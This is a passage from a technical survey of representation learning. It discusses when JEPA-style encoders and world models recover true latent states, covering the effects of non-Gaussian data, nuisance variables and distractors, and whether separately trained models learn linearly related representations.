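|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981, 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.959, 0.928 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.915, 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

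Klindt and colleagues emphasize that R² never exceeds 0.5, but that limit applies only to predicting the representation from the joint angles. A linear probe that predicts the angles from the representation reaches an R² of about 0.8 for each joint with the best encoder. The policy data therefore produced a distorted representation from which a linear probe can still recover much of the state.

The policy data violate several assumptions at once. The angles are not Gaussian, since wrist angles cluster around two positions near the joint's limits. The wrist angle also changes faster than the shoulder angle, whereas the theorem requires equal rates. In addition, 13.6% of the shoulder angles lie more than half a turn from zero, where they produce the same images as angles a full turn away. Every encoder was also evaluated on the same test images with Gaussian poses, which matched the training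 distribution in only one of the two conditions.

Because all of this changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each violation contributes. The correlations do provide some evidence about one violation, the unequal rates. If the angles were Gaussian, the squared shoulder angle would have a correlation of 0.992² = 0.984 at eight frames, enough to displace the wrist under whitening. At 32 frames its correlation would be only 0.920, below the wrist's 0.928, and the rates would satisfy the condition of Zhang and colleagues. Recovery was no better at 32 frames, so unequal rates are unlikely to be the whole problem.

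Unequal rates can do harm on their own. In a Gaussian simulation where the rates differed, Klindt and colleagues found that the encoder replaced the fast variable with the quadratic function of the slow one, as the theory predicts. Nicollier and colleagues isolated the wrapping of the angles, but their score of 0.493 for a Gaussian target is not comparable with the 0.50 here, because it mainly reflects having too few outputs.

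Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk with equal steps in all directions. The comparison supports this for the arm, but it does not show whether such exploration helps by making the angles more Gaussian, equalizing the rates or avoiding full turns.

### Straight lines as plans

A simple planning test then used the same encoders. The planner encodes a start image and a goal image, draws a straight line between the two representations, and looks up the nearest of 10,000 stored images at each of 15 steps along it. The joint angles of those images form a path. The score is the path's length divided by the straight-line distance between the start and goal angles, so 1 is ideal.

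Over 30 start-goal pairs, planning with the best encoder trained on Gaussian data was statistically indistinguishable from planning with the true angles. The best encoder trained on policy data gave longer, curved paths. Across all encoders, paths became shorter as R² rose.

This supports the claim that linear recovery makes straight-line plans work, but the two measurements overlap heavily because R² measures how close the composed map is to linear, and any invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight. The test therefore wouldn't distinguish a rotation from a map that stretches one joint tenfold, although such stretching would change which poses a planner measures as close to the goal. The planner also doesn't choose motor commands, so the test doesn't check a learned predictor of the effects of actions.

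### Photographs without known latent variables

For natural images, Klindt and colleagues used ImageNet-X, which provides human annotations of 17 factors such as pose, colour and background. They trained linear probes to detect these factors in 64-dimensional representations. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine factors with more than 1,000 samples, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Encoder | Accuracy |
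|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.677 |
| iBOT | 0.628 |
| DINO | 0.589 |
| DINOv2, with far more training data | 0.656 |
| DINOv3, with far more training data | 0.645 |
| Untrained network | 0.545 |
| Raw pixels | 0.533 |

LeJEPA, iBOT and DINO share an architecture, a training set and a schedule, so this is a reasonable comparison of objectives. It is not entirely even, because LeJEPA's loss directly shapes its 64 outputs, while the other encoders' 64 numbers come from compressing 768 features, which discards some of their information.

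The result is weak evidence for identifiability. The annotations record pose only as yes or no, and nobody knows which continuous variables generated the photographs. Even LeJEPA's probes had an accuracy of only 0.605 for pose and 0.594 for background. Nonlinear probes raised its average over all 17 factors by only 0.02, so the low scores don't come mainly from information that a linear probe misses. The annotations may be noisy, or the encoder may have dropped the factors. The Gaussian constraint also held only approximately at LeJEPA's outputs, and the features one stage earlier in the network were about fifty times further from Gaussian.

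### Whether the Gaussian world is realistic

The simulations show that the theorem's predictions hold when data are generated to satisfy its assumptions. They can't show that natural data are generated in a similar way, and direct measurements give some reason for doubt. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott et al., 2020) measured how the position and size of objects changed between video frames, using over 300,000 transitions. Most changes were tiny and a few were very large. The best-fitting distribution had a shape parameter of about 0.5, compared with 2 for a Gaussian. Position and size also depended on each other.

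In the Gaussian world, the change z′ − z would be Gaussian, so these variables don't fit. Some of the mismatch may come from pooling objects that move at different speeds, since a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians also has heavy tails. Positions in an image are also not necessarily the variables an encoder should recover. Heavy tails can help recovery because they single out the coordinate axes, as Laplace noise does. The same paper proves recovery up to order and sign for independent variables with such sparse changes, if the learner's model has the correct form.

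Methods can fail to recover latent variables from real sensor data even when experimenters control those variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, photographed a light source through two rotating polarizers and tried to recover its colours and the polarizers' angles. One method's estimates had a mean correlation of 0.891 with the true settings on simulated images, but only 0.285 on real ones. They attribute the gap to sensor noise and flickering light, which the simulator left out. They did not test LeJEPA, but its theorem likewise assumes an observation map that loses no information.

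Reizinger and colleagues, whose position paper shares two authors with the LeJEPA paper, argue that identifiability theory should start from such observations. They think an identifiability guarantee is valuable only if it describes real phenomena or leads to a theory that does. Theorists often choose assumptions about the world because they make a proof possible. For example, the usual model of positive pairs on a sphere can't describe the heavy cropping that works well in practice. Most results also don't account for batch size, which determined the outcome at 4,096 dimensions.

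The paper proposing Singular Identifiability Theory acknowledges that most progress in the field has come from engineering and scale, and that its proposed extension is still only a blueprint. Its more immediate request is for image datasets on the scale of ImageNet with known latent variables. The 2020 video study is a small precedent, since it included test images whose objects move according to the measured statistics. Training LeJEPA on such data would test the Gaussian assumption against realistic motion, and the learned representation could still be compared with the true state.

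## Simulations of underspecified constraints

Theory predicts what a LeJEPA encoder should learn in a Gaussian world. Many practical systems instead train on a sum of several losses, with weights found by trial and error. There is no theorem for what state this combined loss should produce, but simulations can still show what such systems learn.

### Six requirements for a learned state

Quellec lists six properties that designers commonly want from a learned state, and distinguishes each property from the loss used as a proxy for it and from the test of whether training achieved it. In the table, r is the current representation, r′ is the next representation, F is a learned transition function, c is a nuisance variable, and I is mutual information.

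| Property wanted | Loss in Quellec's benchmark | Test after training |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive sufficiency: r predicts the future as well as the whole past does | Error in predicting later measurements | Prediction error five steps ahead |
| Minimality: I(r; past) is as small as possible | Absolute size of the outputs | Average absolute size, as a description only |
| Temporal coherence: r′ ≈ F(r) | ‖F(r) − r′‖² | One-step transition error |
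| Observation compatibility: the current observation is plausible given r | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error |
| Invariance: r is independent of c | Success of a classifier that guesses c from r, which the encoder learns to defeat | Success of a new classifier, and agreement between two versions of a trajectory that differ only in c |
| Structure: r has a chosen geometry or organization | Penalties on low spread and on correlations, as in VICReg | Linear probe for the true state, and whether neighbouring states stay neighbours |

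A loss can fall without producing the property it is meant to enforce. Halving every output halves the minimality loss but removes no information. Training can also produce an encoder whose nuisance information one particular classifier misses but another would find, so Quellec trains new classifiers afterwards. The tests for prediction, transitions and reconstruction are less independent of training, since they mostly repeat the training loss on new data.

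### A point mass and twelve measurements

The benchmark simulates a point mass that moves in a bounded area and bounces off the edges. Its true state is two position coordinates and two velocities. At each moment the encoder receives 12 measurements and outputs four numbers.

Two of the twelve measurements give the position, but with a scale and a shift that are fixed within each episode and vary between episodes. Three more are sensor biases, also fixed within each episode. These scales, shifts and biases are the nuisance variables, and each episode draws them from one of four conditions. One measurement is a constant. The other six, which include the velocities, don't depend on the nuisance variables. Without noise, these six determine the true state almost everywhere, so an encoder could ignore the nuisance variables without losing any information about the state.

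Quellec tried 200 weightings of the six losses, with five random seeds for each. The table shows three models trained with a single loss and two trained with mixtures, which Quellec labels P2 and P29. The last two columns show how accurately a classifier predicts the nuisance condition, where chance is 25%.

| Training | Prediction error | Transition error | R², linear probe for the state | Nuisance guessed from r | Nuisance guessed from r and the true state |
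|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.017 | 0.255 | 0.63 | 99% | 99% |
| Reconstruction only | 0.643 | 0.231 | 0.69 | 99% | 100% |
| Temporal coherence only | 0.427 | 0.000008 | 0.09 | 51% | 81% |
| P2 | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 31% | 76% |
| P29 | 0.093 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 27% | 53% |

Training on temporal coherence alone gives almost perfect transitions but a nearly useless state, as expected for a loss that a constant representation minimizes. We can learn little from the high prediction error in that row, because this loss doesn't train the decoder that turns representations back into measurements. Reconstruction alone has a similar problem, since it doesn't train the transition function needed for a forecast.

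P29 gives most of its weight to temporal coherence, with small weights on prediction, minimality, invariance and structure. Its state is also more robust than the one learned with prediction only. When Quellec moved the nuisance variables outside their training range, the linear probe's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for P29 and from 0.63 to 0.42 for prediction only.

### Why the better state predicts worse

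P29's prediction error is more than five times that of the model trained only to predict, because five of the twelve prediction targets depend on the nuisance variables. If the representation contains no information about those variables beyond what the true state provides, the best forecast of a shifted position is its average over the possible scales and shifts. The variation around that average remains as error.

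Quellec calculates that this error is at least 0.0885 when averaged over the twelve measurements, or 0.0894 with measurement noise. The 0.0885 comes entirely from the five affected measurements, which have errors of about 0.21 each. P29 is therefore close to the best that a nuisance-free state could do, and only a representation that keeps nuisance information can reach an error of 0.017.

P2 shows how the floor can expose information that a simple test misses. A classifier that sees only the representation correctly identifies the nuisance condition 31% of the time, not far above chance. But P2's prediction error is below the floor, so the representation must contain more nuisance information than this accuracy suggests. The last column confirms this, with accuracy reaching 76% when the classifier also receives the true state. For example, a stored value of 0.7 could mean position 0.5 with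 a shift of 0.2, or position 0.7 with no shift, so the shift can be recovered only if the position is known. By the same test, P29 also keeps some nuisance information.

In a control experiment, Quellec changed the targets instead of penalizing nuisance information. Quellec kept P2's weights for prediction, reconstruction and temporal coherence, set the invariance weight to zero, and trained the model to predict and reconstruct only the six measurements unaffected by the nuisance variables. The encoder still received all twelve. Accuracy at guessing the nuisance condition from the representation fell to 25.8%, while a nonlinear probe still recovered the state five steps ahead with an R² of 0.949. The small representation may have helped, because the true state needs all four outputs. The method also requires knowing which measurements the nuisance variables affect.

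Quellec cautions that the benchmark illustrates how constraints shape the state but doesn't establish identifiability. Each weighting is a different objective, so the representations could differ even if every objective had a unique optimum. A direct test would keep one objective fixed and compare its optima. The benchmark is also easy in that a single observation reveals most of the state. Choosing P29 also depended on scores that require the true state, which a designer working with real data wouldn't have.

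### Encoding the background instead of the object

The nuisance variables in this benchmark are easy to predict because they stay constant within an episode. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) had found that a JEPA can encode constant features and none of the state. Sobal and colleagues trained JEPAs on short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background, and gave the predictor each displacement of the dot as an action. The noise changed with every frame in some videos, while in others it stayed fixed for the whole video but differed between videos.

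With changing noise, a linear probe could locate the dot from the representations of JEPAs trained with VICReg or a contrastive loss. With fixed noise, the probe failed, even with each method tuned separately for each type and level of noise. A reconstruction model located the dot with either kind of noise, except when the noise was very bright.

Suppose an encoder copies noise values from the background and a predictor copies its input. The prediction error is then zero. VICReg's other two terms are also zero, because the copied values vary between videos and are uncorrelated. The LeJEPA theorem relies on the same preference for slow features, but here the slowest features are irrelevant.

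The dot is just as predictable as the background, because its next position depends only on its current position and the action. An encoder that kept the dot could also reach zero loss, so the objective doesn't favour the background. Training probably ends up with the background because copying a constant is easier to learn.

A second experiment used three dots: one that the actions control, one that moves unpredictably, and one that stays still within each video. The table gives the error in locating two of them, as a fraction of the square's side.

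| Method | Controlled dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.265 |

With VICReg, the controlled dot was harder to locate than with an untrained network. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder so that a second network can infer the action from two successive representations, lost the stationary dot instead.

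Later JEPAs changed how they prevent collapse more than they changed this preference. LeWorldModel uses SIGReg, which constrains the whole shape of the distribution of representations, but an encoder that copied Gaussian background noise would also satisfy it. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio et al., 2026) reports a similar failure in a world with two balls, where actions move one ball and the other moves by itself and bounces off the walls. Distances between LeWorldModel's representations had a rank correlation of 0.42 with differences in the free ball's position, but −0.01 with differences in the controlled ball's position. A planner tasked with bringing the controlled ball to a target succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

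The planning failure is better evidence than the correlation, because the correlation was also close to zero on two tasks where planning usually worked. LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 85% of trials on Reacher and 66% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

### Training the state on known physical quantities

The most direct remedy is to specify some of what the representation must contain. During training, Zhu and colleagues add a small network that must compute the positions and sizes of chosen objects from the representation, then discard the network afterwards. Yu and colleagues analysed the same kind of auxiliary task, but with the reward in place of object positions.

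Identical objects complicate this, because nothing determines which ball should come first in a list. Zhu and colleagues therefore use sums of sines and cosines of the objects' coordinates, which don't depend on the order. A plain sum of positions doesn't either, but it is the same for balls at 1 and 3 as for two balls at 2. The sum of cosines is −0.45 for the first pair and −0.83 for the second.

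In the world with two balls, the extra network raised planning success from 1.1% to 92.4% for four-step plans and from 0% to 62.1% for eight-step plans. On four standard tasks, where LeWorldModel already worked, the gains were 2 to 5 percentage points. The designer has to know which objects matter and where they are in every training image. Zhu and colleagues took the positions from the simulator, although an object detector could supply them in principle.

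*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint angles that robots usually record. Its method, PSG-JEPA, adds two temporary networks to LeWorldModel. One computes the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand pose from a single representation, and the other computes the change in joint angles from two representations up to three steps apart.

On the cube task, probes could barely recover the rotation of the robot's hand from LeWorldModel's representation, with a correlation of at most 0.11. PSG-JEPA raised this to 0.98 with a nonlinear probe. Hand rotation was one of the training targets, so this improvement is unsurprising, and performance on later tasks is a more independent test. A planning network trained briefly on the frozen representations succeeded in 95.0% of trials with PSG-JEPA and 80.7% with LeWorldModel. On a real two-armed robot, the average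 success rate over three tasks was 79.3%, compared with 60.0%.

Yan and colleagues also removed each temporary network in turn, which shows that a readable state and a useful one can come apart.

| Version | Mean correlation, linear probes for the robot's state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| State network only | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Change network only | 0.69 | 93.3% |
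| Both | 0.94 | 95.0% |

The state network made the state much easier to read out but hardly helped planning, while the change network did the reverse. This is probably because the planning network chooses actions by comparing the current representation with the goal's, so it benefits from training that makes differences between representations meaningful.

### Training the state to reveal actions

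Inverse dynamics needs no measurements of the state, only a record of the actions. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use it as the only guard against collapse. Their loss is

E‖P(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖² + λ E‖D(f(x), f(x′)) − a‖²,

where the network D estimates the action a from two successive representations. If the encoder output the same vector for every picture, D could do no better than guess the average action, so a complete collapse keeps the second term high.

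Ivashkov and colleagues tested what a representation trained with this loss retains in simple worlds of moving dots. The 64-dimensional representation varied significantly in four directions when two dots were controlled independently, and in two when the dots always moved together. A dot that moved at random added no directions. Encoding it would have raised the prediction error without improving D, so leaving it out gives a lower loss.

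The loss penalizes neither keeping nor dropping a stationary object in the representation. Sobal and colleagues' inverse-dynamics model, which had nearly the same loss, lost the stationary dot. A robot that has to avoid a fixed obstacle might therefore need another constraint.

On the cube task, planning succeeded in 84% of trials with inverse dynamics and 59% with SIGReg, and the two were about equal on three simpler tasks. Inverse dynamics was worse at representing some objects that the robot moves only by pushing. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, a linear probe recovered the block's orientation with an R² of 0.66 for inverse dynamics and 0.93 for SIGReg. Inverse dynamics also assumes that the action is visible in the change between two frames. If the recorded policy always times its actions to match some uncontrollable event, the encoder may also keep information about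 that event.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) combines inverse dynamics with SIGReg and divides the representation into two blocks. The action must be recoverable from the controllable block, whose predictor receives the action as input. The other block's predictor does not receive the action, and a penalty discourages that block from encoding it. The planner uses only the controllable block. The table shows planning success without distractors and with two coloured rectangles as distractors at the edges of the image.

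| Task | LeWorldModel | Inverse dynamics without SIGReg | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
| Push-T | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| Cube | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |
| Moving between two rooms | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |

With two distractor rectangles, inverse dynamics alone accounts for nearly all the improvement on three of the four tasks. Dividing the representation helps mainly on Reacher and when there are more distractors. As the number of distractors grew, success with inverse dynamics alone fell to 27% on Push-T and 46% in the two rooms, while CF-JEPA still succeeded 57% and 82% of the time. Without distractors, CF-JEPA was 25 points behind LeWorldModel on Reacher and 18 points on Push-T.

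Small differences in these comparisons deserve caution. Byrd and colleagues took the no-distractor scores for the other two methods from earlier papers. Zhu, Ivashkov, Byrd and their colleagues all plan by searching over action sequences. Yet the success rates they report on the cube task for LeWorldModel or its SIGReg equivalent range from 59% to 74%, a spread larger than many of the gains in their papers.

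The division also assumes that actions never affect the distractors. Byrd and colleagues note that it can't handle something that blocks the view of the task. They also tuned the weight on inverse dynamics separately for each task.

### Relevant features that nobody can predict or control

A feature can matter for a task even if the agent can neither predict nor influence it. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a simple example. A patch in the corner of a small image shows a bit that is randomly resampled at each step, and the agent earns a reward if its action matches the bit.

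| Training | Accuracy of a linear probe for the bit |
|---|---|
| JEPA | 51% |
| JEPA with actions | 52% |
| JEPA with inverse dynamics, random actions | 52% |
| Reconstruction | 100% |
| JEPA with reward labels | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the three JEPAs without reward labels kept essentially nothing about the bit. Their representations still varied in about 40 directions, so they had not collapsed. The JEPA's accuracy also stayed below 56% as Pendharkar increased the representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions, so the problem was not too few dimensions. In a related environment, the JEPA recovered the bit only as Pendharkar made it more predictable, although the bit's importance for the reward never changed.

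Reconstruction kept the bit because it kept everything, including features with no effect on the reward. Training with reward labels kept only the relevant features. It also needed few labels, since the probe's accuracy was 77% with rewards on 2% of the transitions, but the designer still has to know the task in advance. Inverse dynamics could also preserve the bit if the recorded actions depended on it, but those actions would have to come from an agent that already responds to the bit.

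## Agreement between separately trained models

Real photographs, videos and texts, unlike simulations, don't come with a true state to compare a representation with. Researchers can still train two encoders separately and check whether they learn the same representation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse in such a check. A training method has statistical identifiability if all its optimal encoders agree with one another up to a simple map, and structural identifiability if they all agree with the variables that generated the data.

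Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two encoders that are both rotations of the true state are also rotations of each other. The converse can fail, as it does for the robot arm with the slow shoulder and the jittery wrist. The optimal whitened encoder with two outputs represents the shoulder variable and its square instead of the wrist. Any two encoders that reach this optimum agree up to a rotation, even if their inputs come from different cameras. A linear regression from one representation to the other has an R² of 1, but a regression from either one to the wrist has an R² of 0.

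Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two optimal encoders differ by more than a rotation, the objective doesn't determine the state up to a rotation. If they agree, we know only that training favours one representation, which could be the wrong one.

### Equal predictions, linearly related representations

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved an early result of the statistical kind. It applies to models that choose an answer y with probability

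p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) represents the input, g(y) is a learned vector for each answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. Many image classifiers and some contrastive methods have the same form.

Suppose a second model, with functions f* and g*, assigns exactly the same probabilities. If we take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, A and B, the denominators cancel:

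(g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g*(A) − g*(B))·f*(x).

Each pair of answers gives one linear equation. If the representations have M dimensions, the diversity condition requires M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Solving the M equations gives f(x) = Af*(x) for an invertible matrix A. A classifier needs at least M + 1 classes to provide these M pairs.

The proof uses no assumptions about how the world produces x, so it doesn't relate f to any true state. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2. The final layers, which the theorem covers, were more linearly related across models than three earlier layers were. For contrastive models trained on small photographs, the linear similarity increased with training time, dataset size and network width.

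### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Separately trained models never make exactly equal predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models can have very different representations even when their predictions are nearly equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average log ratio of two models' probabilities, with each answer weighted by its probability under one of the models, so it almost ignores answers to which both models assign very low probability.

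The construction rearranges the labels. In a small version with four labels, each label has a vector of length ρ = 10 in the plane, and each image's representation has length 1 and points along the vector of the image's label.

| Label | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° |
| Dog | 90° | 180° |
| Ship | 180° | 90° |
| Horse | 270° | 270° |

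Both models give the correct label a probability of 0.9999. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "dog" a probability of about 0.00005 and "ship" about 0.000000002, while the second model swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.0005, and it approaches zero as ρ grows, while the representations stay the same. No linear map relates the two models' representations, because a linear map keeps opposite points opposite, and cats and ships are at opposite points in the first model but at right angles in the second.

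Nielsen and colleagues measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two representations are linear functions of each other and 0 if no linear combination of one correlates with any linear combination of the other. In their version of the construction, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

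Such rearrangements are especially likely when every input has a single correct label. The training loss then approaches zero for either arrangement as the label vectors grow, so the difference in loss between them vanishes. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one and between the cars and the horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Although the classifiers performed about equally well, their predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room to arrange ten classes except around a circle.

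To restore the guarantee, we have to compare log probabilities, which are sensitive to differences between unlikely answers. The 2025 paper defines a distance based on how much the differences between two models' suitably scaled log probabilities vary. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of how dissimilar the models' representations are is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, this bound is informative only for ε below 0.25. The two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them.

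Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found that a simpler distance, the logit distance, also bounds how similar two models' representations are. The logits are the numbers f(x)·g(y), shifted to have mean zero over the answers, and the logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logit vectors. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, provided the logits vary enough in every direction of the representation. In the example with four labels, the logit distance is √2 ρ, or about 14, and it grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

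If every probability is at least some τ, the KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only weakly. For τ = 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 190. The limit is even weaker for language models, which give most tokens far smaller probabilities. This weakness matters when engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, because they usually do so by minimizing the KL divergence. In the 2026 experiments, minimizing a logit distance instead preserved more of the large model's linear structure.

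### Near-identifiability and ICA

Roeder's theorem covers only the last layer before the output. Nelson and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers, including the representations of autoencoders, and allow for a small error. They split a network into an encoder f and a decoder g and make two main assumptions:

1. All optimal networks compute the same output g(f(x)). Under squared error, for example, the optimal output is the average target given the input.
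2. The decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L.

Any two optimal encoders then agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). Applying the first decoder and then inverting the second maps one representation to the other. Neither step changes distances much, so the combined map is nearly rigid. The error bound rises quickly with L, and the square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 0.46 at L = 0.1.

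This assumption restricts the network rather than the world, but it is hard to check in a large model. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a JEPA, because a JEPA predicts another learned representation, so its output can differ between optimal networks.

Linear ICA can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Whitening reduces the ambiguity to a rotation, and ICA then picks the axes along which the data look least Gaussian. If two representations are nearly the same up to a linear map, ICA finds nearly the same axes in both, up to order and sign. ICA requires non-Gaussian representations, so it wouldn't work on a LeJEPA encoder that met its Gaussian target exactly.

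For two masked autoencoders (which reconstruct hidden parts of an image), Nelson and colleagues measured the average distance between matched representations as a fraction of the representations' overall diameter. This distance was 0.197 when they could only reorder the coordinates and 0.109 with the best rigid map, fitted on matched examples. ICA reached 0.145 without any matching, which is 59% of the improvement from the best rigid map. For two small language models, ICA achieved only 25% of that improvement.

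Nelson and colleagues also prove that ICA approximately recovers the true variables, up to order and sign, if those variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the observation map nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. They tested this on four image datasets with known factors, scoring how far each learned number depends on only one factor. ICA raised the average score of a plain autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialized method. On the only dataset of real photographs, however, a specialized method did better (0.51 compared with 0.44). They chose the training settings using the true factors, so these are best-case scores.

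Nelson and colleagues ran their largest test on OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changed the cells, but images also differ between plates and experiments for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered from unaltered cells and tested them on plates left out of the training. The table shows the AUROC averaged over six genes. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one. The last column shows how much better the most-used quarter of the features predicted the alteration than the rest did.

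| Representation | Average AUROC | Advantage of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 16% |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 33% |
| Whitened, with ICA | 0.73 | 39% |
| Whitened, with a random rotation | 0.70 | 29% |

The last three versions contain the same information, but their classifiers use decision trees, which split on one feature at a time, so the choice of axes can still affect the result. ICA's axes helped for all six genes, though whitening accounts for more than half of the total gain. Nobody knows the true biological variables in these images, so the test is evidence that ICA's axes are useful features, but it doesn't establish that they match those variables.

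### JEPAs that see different views

*Social-JEPA* tests whether separately trained JEPAs learn linearly related representations. The invariance of their loss allows this but doesn't guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues trained each encoder from scratch on its own views, with no shared parameters or data. They then fitted a linear map from one 384-dimensional representation to the other on matched images and tested it on new matched pairs. They used two datasets, one of toys photographed from different angles and one of recordings from cameras on a car.

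| Views seen by the two encoders | R² of the linear map |
|---|---|
| Toys from angles 160° apart | 0.891 |
| Front and rear cameras of a car | 0.852 |
| Front and side cameras of a car | 0.838 |
| Toys, with image patches shuffled | 0.720 |
| Toys, with all pixels shuffled | 0.616 |

These values are high, but the shuffled images make them harder to interpret. Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape, so an R² of 0.616 must come largely from simpler properties that matched images share, such as overall brightness. The front and rear cameras also record different cars, so if one representation predicts most of the other, both may consist mainly of features of the whole scene, such as the weather or the type of road.

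Agreement also appeared in models other than JEPAs. On the toys, a masked autoencoder reached 0.882 and the contrastive method MoCo v3 0.987. On ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues give the JEPA's R² as 0.873 in one comparison and 0.489 in another, without explaining the difference. A linear classifier moved from one encoder to the other had an accuracy of 51.7% with the fitted map and 49.6% without it. This is weak evidence that the map is useful, because the classifier moved without it should have done much worse if the two encoders used unrelated coordinates.

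### The Platonic Representation theorem

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such agreement is part of a wider trend. They found that as vision and language models grow, they measure distances between items in increasingly similar ways, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Others accept the convergence but dispute the explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the models converge to, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) considers the appeal to an underlying truth unmotivated. Architecture may matter too. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), predictors built on different transformer image encoders became similar when trained to predict state changes, but a predictor built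 on a convolutional network remained dissimilar.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, turn the hypothesis into a theorem for an idealized case. Each modality m, such as images or text, has its own observation map g_m and its own encoder f_m. The theorem assumes that:

1. The world has finitely many states, and different states look different in every modality.
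2. Positive pairs connect the same world states with the same probabilities in every modality.
3. Rotating the representations doesn't change the loss, and training reaches its global minimum.
4. All functions of the world state that minimize the loss are rotations or reflections of one another.

There is then a single function h* of the world state such that

f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h*(z)

for every modality, where each Q_m is a rotation or reflection. The proof is short. As with slow features, the observation map doesn't affect which functions of the state are optimal. Every modality therefore poses the same optimization problem, and by the fourth assumption its solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection.

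This result is statistical and applies across modalities. The positive pairs determine h*, which need not equal z or even contain all of it. If one JEPA were trained on video of the robot arm and another on depth-sensor data, both could meet these conditions and still omit the wrist from their representations.

The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption, that the optimal encoder is unique up to rotation or reflection. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for the alignment loss with exact whitening, as long as the slowest features that fit into the representation are strictly slower than the next one. But their experiments use LeJEPA with SIGReg, for which they only assume uniqueness. The assumption can fail in a finite world. In Xu's example with two scenes in two versions each, LeJEPA's loss has optimal encoders that are not related by a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues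 prove uniqueness under an exact Gaussian constraint, but for an infinite Gaussian world. The new theorem also leaves out learned predictors, so it doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions.

If the modalities have different positive pairs, a second theorem gives an upper bound on the disagreement under whitening. The bound grows with the difference between the two sets of pairs and shrinks as the gap between the last included feature and the next one widens. In 300 random simulated worlds, the actual disagreement was at most 18% of the bound.

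### Two views of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun call two observations of the same scene good views. For example, two people's captions for one photograph share only the scene. Bad views are two altered copies of a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden in each copy, so they share the caption's wording as well as its subject. If the wording is more predictable from one copy to the other than the least predictable scene feature the encoder would otherwise represent, a whitened encoder uses at least one output for wording. No rotation can match that output to anything in an image encoder.

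They argue that next-token prediction resembles training on bad views, because the start of a document and its continuation share an author and a style. They present this as a prediction to test, since their theorem about bad views doesn't cover next-token models.

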